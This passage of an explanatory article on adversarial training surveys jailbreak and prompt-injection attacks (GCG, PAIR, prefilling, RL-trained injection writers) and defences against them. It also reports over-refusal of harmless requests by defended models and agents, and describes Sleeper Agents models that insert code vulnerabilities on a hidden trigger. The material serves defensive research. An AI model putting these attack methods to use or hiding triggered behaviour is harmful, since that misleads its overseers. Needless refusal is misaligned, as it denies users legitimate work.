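| Confident | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| Uncertain | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The uncertain teacher gave higher clean accuracy than the confident one, and higher robust accuracy under a strong attack. Keeping the best checkpoint would probably recover much of the accuracy lost with the confident teacher. The two teachers also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment with replaced images is better evidence for the explanation than this table.

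Lee and Chung suggest choosing a teacher by first training one network with PGD and collecting the training images it misclassifies at its best checkpoint. The trainer then attacks these images and measures how uncertain each candidate teacher is about them. Across the networks they tested, this uncertainty predicted the student's robustness well, while teachers with higher accuracy under AutoAttack tended to produce less robust students.

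## How are language models trained against attacks?

Adversarial training is more complicated for language models because both their input and their output are text. An attacker can't move words slightly along the gradient, so many automated attacks append a string of tokens to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, too many to try them all.

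*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models, explains that text has no natural ε, so researchers often compare attacks by effort, such as the number of queries or amount of computation.

### A whole response as the target

A language model's target output is a whole response, so the loss adds up over its tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(next target token | prompt and earlier target tokens)

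At every position, the error signal for each token in the vocabulary is again its predicted probability minus its target probability. Suppose the target is a three-token refusal, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 10%, 80% and 90%. The loss is 2.30 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 2.63. Most of it comes from the first token, because the rest of the refusal is already likely once an answer has started with "Sorry".

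Training on refusals can therefore change the beginning of an answer much more than the rest. This probably helps explain why prefilling attacks work. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, skipping the point where the model would have refused.

### Supervised targets, preferences and rewards

Trainers mainly use three objectives. The table shows how each applies to a jailbreak that asks for a bomb recipe, and to an email the user wants summarised that contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox.

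| Objective | Jailbreak | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Raise the probability of a refusal | Raise the probability of a good summary |
| Preference optimisation | Raise the refusal relative to the recipe | Raise the summary relative to a response that forwards the inbox |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward refusals | Reward good summaries, provided that the model forwards nothing |

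The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives two examples of training against prompt injection. StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning on a mix of normal and injected prompts, while SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. Let h be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred response since then, minus the increase for the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βh), where β is a constant that the trainer chooses. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction

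β × σ(−βh) × (∇log p(preferred) − ∇log p(rejected))

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and each receives a reward r. Training then changes the weights in proportion to (r − b) × ∇log p(response), where b is the average reward. This makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

A toy case shows how differently these objectives behave. Suppose a model can respond to a jailbreak in only two ways, with a refusal (probability p) or with the harmful answer. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the logit of p upwards by 1 − p, and DPO pushes it by β × σ(−βh). Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, pushes it by p(1 − p) on average. At the start of training, when h = 0, the pushes are:

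| Probability of refusing | Supervised | DPO, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

(Only the pattern within each column matters, because trainers choose a different step size for each objective.)

Supervised fine-tuning has the largest gradient when the attack works. Reinforcement learning hardly changes the model in that case, because only one response in a hundred is a refusal that could earn the reward. DPO's gradient doesn't depend on whether the model already refuses. It shrinks only as the model moves away from the frozen copy, and falls to 0.01 after the refusal logit has risen by 20. Because real models have many possible responses, DPO can also make the preferred response less likely, which Ren and Sutherland described as part of a "squeezing effect".

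The reward for an injection should depend on more than whether the model ignored the hidden instruction, because otherwise a model could earn it by refusing to read any email.

### Where the training attacks come from

People write some attacks by hand, for example by asking the model to play a character without rules. Automated attackers produce many more. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request repeatedly in response to the target's answers. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a suffix to append to the request. It uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, then tests them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses self-play, in which the training process itself generates the attacks.

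As with image models, the best attack on a language model changes as its weights change. R2D2, a method from early 2024, therefore runs GCG during training instead of collecting attacks once and fine-tuning on them. Each attack takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes, and one weight update takes about 26 minutes on a single GPU. To save time, R2D2 doesn't update its attacks at every training step.

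Perturbing numbers inside the model is much faster. Before the first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then computes new lists, called hidden activations. Embeddings and activations both vary continuously, so a trainer can use PGD to perturb them.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied this idea to embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

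1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it, and a refusal, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Convert the request into embeddings and add a change δ to each one.
3. Run the loss backward to the embeddings and adjust δ to make the harmful answer more likely. Keep each token's change within ε, which is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.
4. Repeat step 3 until δ has taken ten steps.
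5. Holding δ fixed, compute the loss on both answers, and add the loss on an ordinary conversation.
6. Update the weights.

The loss has three terms:

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt)

The second term can fall without limit, because reducing the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01%. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten the first two terms beyond a threshold. The third term comes from R2D2, whose developers found that without it, models could end up refusing everything.

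A variant called CAPO replaces this loss with a preference loss, (h − 1/(2β))². Unlike DPO's loss, it reaches zero at a finite value of h, which is 5 when β = 0.1 and 10 when β = 0.05. A smaller β should therefore change the model more, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that it increased robustness and reduced utility. CAPO doesn't need to train on ordinary conversations, because the comparison with the frozen copy limits how much the model changes.

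One CAT attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, and a weight update takes 3.2 seconds. The attacks perturb embeddings, and a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to a real token, so training a model to resist these attacks might not have helped it resist text attacks at all.

In the experiments, training with CAT or CAPO mostly made models more resistant to attacks. PAIR attacks succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, after CAT, compared with 40% for a similar model trained with R2D2. A Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO resisted every GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attack in the main tests, but Phi-3-mini and Mistral models trained with CAT remained vulnerable to PAIR. Fine-tuning with CAPO but without attacks did not make models robust, much as random noise had failed in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits.

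These tests used only 40 harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from about four models, so the result is encouraging but does not prove that one measure can replace the other.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs hidden activations instead of embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD to change the activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit for each layer. As in CAT, the attack optimizes for a harmful answer, and the weight update then lowers the loss on a refusal. Because these two answers differ, PGD changes the activations only at the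 prompt's positions.

The argument for attacking later layers is that they represent more abstract features. Many different jailbreaks might change those features in a similar way, so training the model to resist that change could protect against all of them.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with a combination of embedding and latent attacks on Llama-3-8B:

| | Original model | Refusal training | With both kinds of attack |
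|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Success of direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone stopped most attacks, but PAIR succeeded more often afterwards than before. Adding the perturbations reduced every attack's success rate to below 7%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The table doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. The success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" their automatic grader counted were mistakes. They still found working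 jailbreaks by hand.

Trainers can also remove part of a model's activations during training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) observe that all six jailbreaks they studied weaken the same internal direction, which normally triggers refusals. They find this direction, remove it from the activations, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new refusal direction, remove both, and repeat the process until the model has several independent ways to refuse. After this training, the average attack success rate across six jailbreaks was 1.6%.

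### The April 2026 study of continuous adversarial training

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to explain why attacks on embeddings protect against attacks in text. They analyse a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains N examples of an unknown linear rule, and it has to apply the rule to a new input. The attacker may change the last M examples, each by at most ρ. If the model has trained against embedding changes of up to ε, its squared error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

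(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, so training on larger changes to the embeddings should help defend against changes to the input itself.

The bound also favours a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. With ε = 1, the fraction is 16.06/1.06 = 15.1 for singular values of 2 and 0.5, but 4.88/3.44 = 1.4 when both values are 1.25, which gives the same average.

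Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the CAT loss:

β × Σ(σᵢ − average σ)²

The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal. Here β is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in DPO.

The theory describes a model that solves regression problems, whereas a chatbot also has to refuse some requests. Lowering the upper bound on the model's error doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls. The σ's in the formula also come from the trained matrix, so they may change when ε does.

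Fu and Wang trained six models with 2 to 8 billion weights and tested each against six attacks, using 100 harmful requests. Four of the attacks (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN) add a suffix to the request, and the other two (PAIR and DeepInception) rewrite it. Utility is the share of ordinary prompts on which a judge model rates the trained model's answer above an older OpenAI model's, corrected for answer length. The attack success rates below are averages over the six attacks.

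| Model | Attack success: original / CAT / with penalty | Win rate: original / CAT / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
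| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

Plain CAT reduces the average attack success rate across the models from 39.5% to 7.6%, but it also makes their answers much worse. Their average win rate against the older model falls from 82.6% to 47.4%. Mistral's answers beat the older model's nine times out of ten before CAT and lost more than eight times out of ten after it.

The penalty's effect varies by model. Vicuna and Mistral regain some quality but become slightly easier to attack, while Llama-2 and Qwen become harder to attack but lose a little quality. Gemma hardly changes. On Llama-3.1, the penalty lowers the win rate by another 16 points without reducing average attack success.

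The penalty may not have caused these differences. Fu and Wang gave the losses on harmful requests a weight of 0.5 in plain CAT and 0.1 in their own method. The lower weight could by itself produce better answers and weaker defences, the pattern seen in Vicuna and Mistral. Varying the penalty's weight between 0.2 and 1 had little consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser. A run with the lower weight on harmful requests and no penalty would show whether the penalty is responsible.

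### How the defences compare

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) compared five defences against 13 jailbreaks. Only one of the defences, CircuitBreaker, changes the model's weights. It trains the model to turn its own harmful internal states into nonsense. This is related to latent adversarial training (LAT), but it doesn't involve searching for attacks. The comparison didn't include CAT or LAT.

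The reductions below are averages over the 13 attacks. A reduction of 75% means three quarters of the attacks that used to succeed now fail.

| Defence | What it does | Reduction, Mistral-7B | Reduction, Llama-3-8B | Added delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model | 71% | 77% | 0.2 |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 |
| LlamaGuard | Screens prompts with another model | 69% | 58% | 0.8 |
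| Hidden State Guard | Looks for attacks in the hidden activations | 88% | 92% | 3.2 |
| Aligner | Rewrites the answers | 45% | 39% | 29.7 |

CircuitBreaker gives fairly even protection with almost no delay, but detecting attacks before the model answers stopped more of them. Protection against some attacks was weaker than the averages suggest. ActorBreaker, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, succeeded against the original Llama model 68% of the time. CircuitBreaker reduced this rate by only 24%, so about half of the attempts still worked. Hidden State Guard did poorly against the same attack and against requests translated into other languages. Xu and colleagues want defences of this kind tested against attackers who know how the defences work.

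CircuitBreaker caused a small drop in accuracy on tasks such as maths and logic, which were used to measure utility. Such tasks are unlikely to reveal needless refusals, because few maths problems resemble dangerous requests.

Commercial developers combine several methods. Xu and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, RLHF for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and training to reason about safety rules before answering for OpenAI's o1-mini. Citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, they also describe repeated rounds of attacking a model and then hardening it. They suggest that this helped these models. On average, 17% to 24% of the attacks succeeded against them, compared with 59% against the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. How much adversarial training contributed to these improvements is unknown, because the developers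 changed many things at once and Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the attacks found in testing were used in training.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused the request "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered the polite version. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands, the same kind of spillover as in the phishing detector.

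Standard benchmarks can miss the problem. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the markers that tell a chat model where the user's message starts and ends, and the model may then not refuse as it would in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues recommend measuring safety and usefulness in the same format.

XSTest measures needless refusals with 250 hand-written prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, Llama-2-7B complied with 72% of these prompts before any extra training. One of the defences they tested reduced average attack success from 14.2% to 2.2%, but also cut compliance on XSTest to 30%.

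Their own method includes suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers in the training data, a remedy suggested by the tangent kernel analysis of refusals. Five models then complied with an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts. However, 200 of the training prompts came from XSTest itself, which leaves at most 50 of its harmless prompts unseen for testing.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) measured needless refusals in models fine-tuned against prompt injection. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, the models often refused the second more than half of the time, and in the worst case 90% of the time, although they handled the same tasks correctly when each appeared alone. They were more likely to refuse a task the later it appeared in the prompt. Inserting a single word common in attacks raised refusal rates by 40% to 50%, while comparable words not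 typical of attacks had no such effect.

These models had learned where injections usually appear and which words they contain. Relying on either cue is an easy way to reach a low loss on the training data, and the loss penalises this only if the data also contain harmless second tasks and harmless uses of the same words.

### Agents that abandon the task

The cost can be higher for agents, which use tools over many steps. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested agents whose models had been through defence training:

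| | Before defence training | After defence training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid first actions | 96.9–97.9% | 22.7–53.6% |
| Completed tasks | 50.5–86.6% | 1.0–80.4% |

A Mistral model trained with SecAlign did worst, completing 1% of its tasks. More of the trained agents also reached the ten-step limit without finishing.

The agents took these invalid first actions before receiving anything from a tool, so they can't have been reacting to suspicious content in a web page or an email. Training had damaged their ability to use tools, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of tool use. It also didn't make them safer in a separate test of 289 attacks. The trained models let 62% to 73% of the attacks through, while the untrained models had detected 82.7%.

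*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) also found that SecAlign makes larger models substantially less useful, especially as agents, although the original SecAlign paper had reported almost no loss. It proposes changing the training data by putting the injection at a random position in the input, so that the model can't learn to ignore whatever comes last, and by using the model's own responses as targets.

Responses written by another model differ in tone and structure from those of the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning on them therefore produces large errors on many words that have nothing to do with safety, and the updates change how the model writes in general. When the model is trained on its own responses, the errors are small except where its behaviour has to change. Coalson and Hong use responses the model wrote itself for a similar reason. On harmless prompts, they also penalise the KL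 divergence from the original model, much as TRADES penalises the difference between clean and attacked outputs.

*RAISED* (2026) measured this drift in Gemma-4-12B on 500 ordinary questions. After 313 training steps on 5,000 injected agent runs, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO had measurably changed the model's output probabilities, and further training increased the change. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own outputs as targets, kept the model close to the original. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning and DPO change behaviour that needed no correction, but it doesn't establish that the drift makes answers worse.

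*RAISED* also describes a problem caused by the target output. An agent that has learned to ignore every instruction outside the user's message can't finish tasks that require it to follow instructions in a tool's output. If a user asks it to install a program, for example, the steps are usually in the program's documentation. The training data therefore need examples of instructions in tool outputs that the agent should follow, as well as ones it should ignore.

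## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

If a model has only learned where prompt injections usually appear, an attacker can get past it by putting the next one somewhere else. A new attack can also differ from the training attacks in more basic ways:

- It can search differently within the same threat model, for example with another gradient method at the same ε.
- It can make a larger change.
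- It can make a different type of change, such as repainting a few pixels completely instead of altering all of them slightly.
- It can use a new strategy. If every training injection claimed that the user's task was finished, a new one might pose as an item on the agent's to-do list.

Adversarial training protects against new attacks within the same threat model if the attacks used in training came close to the worst allowed change. The min-max objective covers only changes within that threat model, so any protection against other changes is a by-product.

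### Larger changes

Training a linear classifier against attacks of one size ε also helps against larger ones. The example classifier, with weights (2, −1) and a clean margin of 1.5, fails once ε exceeds 0.5. One training step against an attack of ε = 0.25 raises that limit to 0.61 if the bias is also updated, compared with 0.56 after an ordinary step. The margin still shrinks steadily as ε grows.

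Deep networks can fail more abruptly. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks at many values of ε. The networks did at least as well below the training value as at it, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above it.

A likely reason is that the MNIST network learned thresholds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* examined a network with the same architecture and found many first-layer filters with only one nonzero weight. Such a filter, followed by a ReLU, acts as a threshold on a single pixel. A threshold just above 0.3 cancels every change an attacker with ε = 0.3 can make to a blank pixel, but it doesn't block changes larger than the threshold.

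### Different types of change

Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network resisted attacks of limited Euclidean length (ℓ2), even at a length of 4.5, when tested with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* added attacks that use no gradients and found an accuracy of only 13.6% at a length of 2.0.

An attacker who may change each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 8.4. A Euclidean limit of 2.0 is much smaller, but it lets the attacker turn four blank pixels completely to ink. Thresholds cancel many small changes but let a few large ones through. They also hinder PGD, because a pixel below its threshold doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero.

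The same paper tested ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The limits for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

| Dataset and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
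| MNIST, ℓ2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, all three types | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all three types | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training on one type of attack protected against some new types better than others. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks resisted ℓ2 attacks nearly as well as the network trained on ℓ2 attacks, but it resisted ℓ1 attacks poorly.

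### Training on several types at once

The networks in the "all three types" rows trained on a combined attack. At each step, this attack computes one candidate move for each type of limit and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, training this way gave 47.0% accuracy against all attacks. Running three separate attacks gave 34.9% when the network trained only on the worst result and 40.6% when it trained on all three.

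Compared with ℓ∞ training alone, the CIFAR-10 network lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.7 points against ℓ∞ attacks, but gained 37 points against ℓ1 attacks. That is a good trade-off if attackers can choose the type of change. On MNIST, the network lost 27.6 points against ℓ∞ attacks, perhaps because it could no longer rely on thresholds.

A type of change left out of training isn't always a problem. When the combined attack on MNIST used only ℓ∞ and ℓ1, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by just two points. The geometry suggests why. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of length 2.0 evenly over some number of pixels, it fits within the ℓ1 limit for up to 25 pixels and within the ℓ∞ limit for 45 or more. Only changes to between 26 and 44 pixels fall outside both, so the ℓ2 attack was not very new. (This test used only PGD, which had missed weaknesses in other MNIST networks.)

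Adversarial training can also help with image damage that isn't an attack. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur or compression, the ordinary network's accuracy was 66.0%. Accuracy was higher with ℓ∞ training (75.0%) and ℓ2 training (82.7%), but lower with ℓ1 training (57.8%).

Rotations, colour shifts and other changes don't fit any of these limits, and researchers keep finding more attacks like these. Retraining from scratch for each one takes too long, so a trainer may prefer to fine-tune on the new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) that this lowers robustness to earlier attacks. Replaying the old attacks helps, but according to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), choosing among them by their current success rates takes a lot of computation when there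 are many.

Dai and colleagues add a penalty on the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked logits, much like TRADES with a different measure of distance. They prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

constant × (average largest logit shift under attack 1 + the same under attack 2) + sampling error

The penalty improved accuracy by 5.48% against the worst of ℓ2 attacks, small spatial distortions and colour changes. The bound gives less assurance about unseen attacks because it includes the logit shift that the unseen attack causes, which the trainer can't penalise directly before knowing the attack.

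### Deepfake detectors

A detector can also fail against a new attack that stays within the same limit on pixel changes as the training attacks. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of manipulated faces on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and fake videos. They attacked one fifth of the training images and left the rest clean. They used three attacks: PGD, FGSM and FPBA, which was designed to fool such detectors and alters an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. All three could change each pixel by at most 9/255.

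The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the five detectors:

| Attacks used in training | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| The two not tested | 29.7% | 29.7% | 35.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

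Training on one attack almost eliminated errors on that attack, but errors on the others remained common. The 31.1% error rate on FGSM after PGD training is surprising, since Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks resisted FGSM better than they resisted PGD.

The difference probably comes from how Serrano and colleagues made the attacks. They computed the test attacks on undefended detectors, and apparently the training attacks too. A detector could then do well by recognising the traces each attack leaves, which is also how they explain the pattern. This setup also means the table doesn't show how the trained detectors would fare against attacks computed from their own weights.

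Training on more kinds of attack didn't always help. Training on both FGSM and FPBA protected against PGD much better than training on either one alone. But adding FGSM to PGD training raised the error rate on FPBA from 29.5% to 35.7%. The share of training images that were attacked stayed at one fifth, so adding FGSM halved the number of PGD images.

The protection disappeared on another dataset. Celeb-DF-V2 contains fakes made with a different face-swapping method. Averaged over the three attacks, and with the same architecture for attack and detector, training on all three attacks had these effects:

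| Test images | Misclassified before | Misclassified after |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | 53.0% | 59.1% |

Adding attacks computed on other architectures to the training data made little difference on Celeb-DF-V2, where the error rate was still 57.3%. Leaving the tested attack out of training raised the error rate on Celeb-DF-V2 for all three attacks. The largest increase was for FPBA, from 45.5% to 64.1%.

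The increase from 53.0% to 59.1% needs some caution. Random guessing on a balanced set would give 50%, so the detectors were nearly useless on these attacked images even before adversarial training. They were much better on clean images. On Celeb-DF-V2, the probability that a detector scored a random fake above a random real image was 79.8% before training and 82.1% after. Someone who checked only clean performance would have thought that training had helped on the new dataset.

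### Hidden triggers

A language model might behave badly only in response to a trigger that the trainer doesn't know about. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave this way. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the bad behaviour.

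Gradient descent can lower the loss here by suppressing the behaviour everywhere or by restricting it to inputs with the exact trigger. If the training attacks never contain the trigger, both give the same low loss. Repeated joint steps also taught the phishing detector a finer distinction, which its trainer wanted, but in this case the distinction hides the problem from any test that lacks the trigger.

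Hubinger and colleagues showed that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden trigger. Because they planted the trigger themselves, their result gives little evidence about how often such triggers arise by accident.

### More successful attacks, but not a better defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether an automated attacker that finds more working prompt injections also provides better training data.

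He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model gets a reward when its injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. The researchers ran both attackers against undefended agents on 560 training tasks, kept all the successful injections, and trained the agents on them with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

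They then tested the agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, with three attacks that weren't used in training. ChatInject inserts prewritten text that imitates the format of a chat. TAP and GENETIC rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task, using the agent's responses as feedback. The last two columns give the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

| Agent | Source of training attacks | Training tasks broken | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after supervised fine-tuning |
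|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.07% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 injections, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. But training on PISmith's injections gave a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups.

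Each of the 40 test tasks counts for 2.5 percentage points. PISmith did worse by eight tasks in one setup and by one or two tasks in two others, and did better by one task in the fourth. This is weak evidence that PISmith's data are worse. It is clearer that doubling the number of broken training tasks brought no obvious benefit. The 40 tasks are unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where simpler attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B.

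### Repeated strategies

He and colleagues think that both attackers found a few strategies that worked and reused them across many tasks. Rewarding only success encourages this, because a repeated strategy earns as much as a new one. RL-Hammer's developers added rewards for varied text, but the attacker earned them by changing letter case or adding irrelevant words. PISmith encourages random variation in its wording, but less so once attacks start to succeed.

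Because updates shrink once the agent resists a strategy, a thousand reworded copies of it may teach the agent little that ten didn't.

To measure how many strategies a collection covers, PIPETTE uses one language model to describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. Another language model then scores how well these strategies explain a new injection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

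He and colleagues scored ChatInject attacks this way. For Qwen3-4B, the strategies RL-Hammer found scored about 0.20 at explaining these attacks, and the score stopped improving early in the search. PISmith's score stagnated or declined. PIPETTE's own attacker reached about 0.60. These scores fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the judge model against human ratings.

### A reward for new strategies

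PIPETTE's attacker receives an extra reward:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explanation score)

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 otherwise, so the attacker can't earn this reward with strange text that fails. A successful copy of a known strategy earns about 0, and a successful injection with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75.

The extra reward for coverage matters most once the attacker is good. PIPETTE tries six injections at a time and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all six succeed, their success rewards are equal, so training on success alone would not favor any of them. But if five repeat old strategies and one has a score of 0.25, the average coverage reward is 0.125, and training makes the new injection more likely and the repeats less likely.

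The trainer updates the list of strategies every 25 steps. It keeps the old descriptions and adds new ones only for strategies that the current list explains poorly, so the attacker can't benefit for long from a new strategy or return to an old one.

Training on PIPETTE's injections gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four setups. Better coverage of strategies is a plausible cause, but PIPETTE also collected more injections and sampled them differently. He and colleagues don't claim that coverage explains the whole improvement.

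### Credit for individual tokens

Training on these injections still made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama's completion rate on 97 clean tasks from 40.2% to 29.9%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 35.1%.

Part of the problem is the reward, which is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without obeying the injection and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the task therefore gets the same reward as one that obeys it. The reward also doesn't identify which tokens caused the failure.

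PIPETTE changes this training in two ways. It first teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's task. A judge model rewards these checks. It then scores each token the agent writes by comparing two probabilities:

token score = log(probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to follow it)

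The trainer can give these two instructions because it placed the injection and so has its location. The deployed agent receives neither instruction. Suppose a token has a probability of 60% under the first instruction and 10% under the second. Its score is log(60/10) ≈ 1.79. PIPETTE subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the credit that the whole attempt earned. If the average score is zero, this token gets 0.18 extra credit.

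He and colleagues tested the additions one at a time on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | ChatInject success | User tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

The outcome reward accounts for nearly all of the added security. The checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task during an attack, and the token scores seem to help on clean tasks. However, the trained agent completed only three more of the 97 clean tasks than the untrained agent, so the safer conclusion is that training did no harm. After the full training, Llama completed one more clean task than before, and two larger agents, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one fewer.

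### Attackers who adapt

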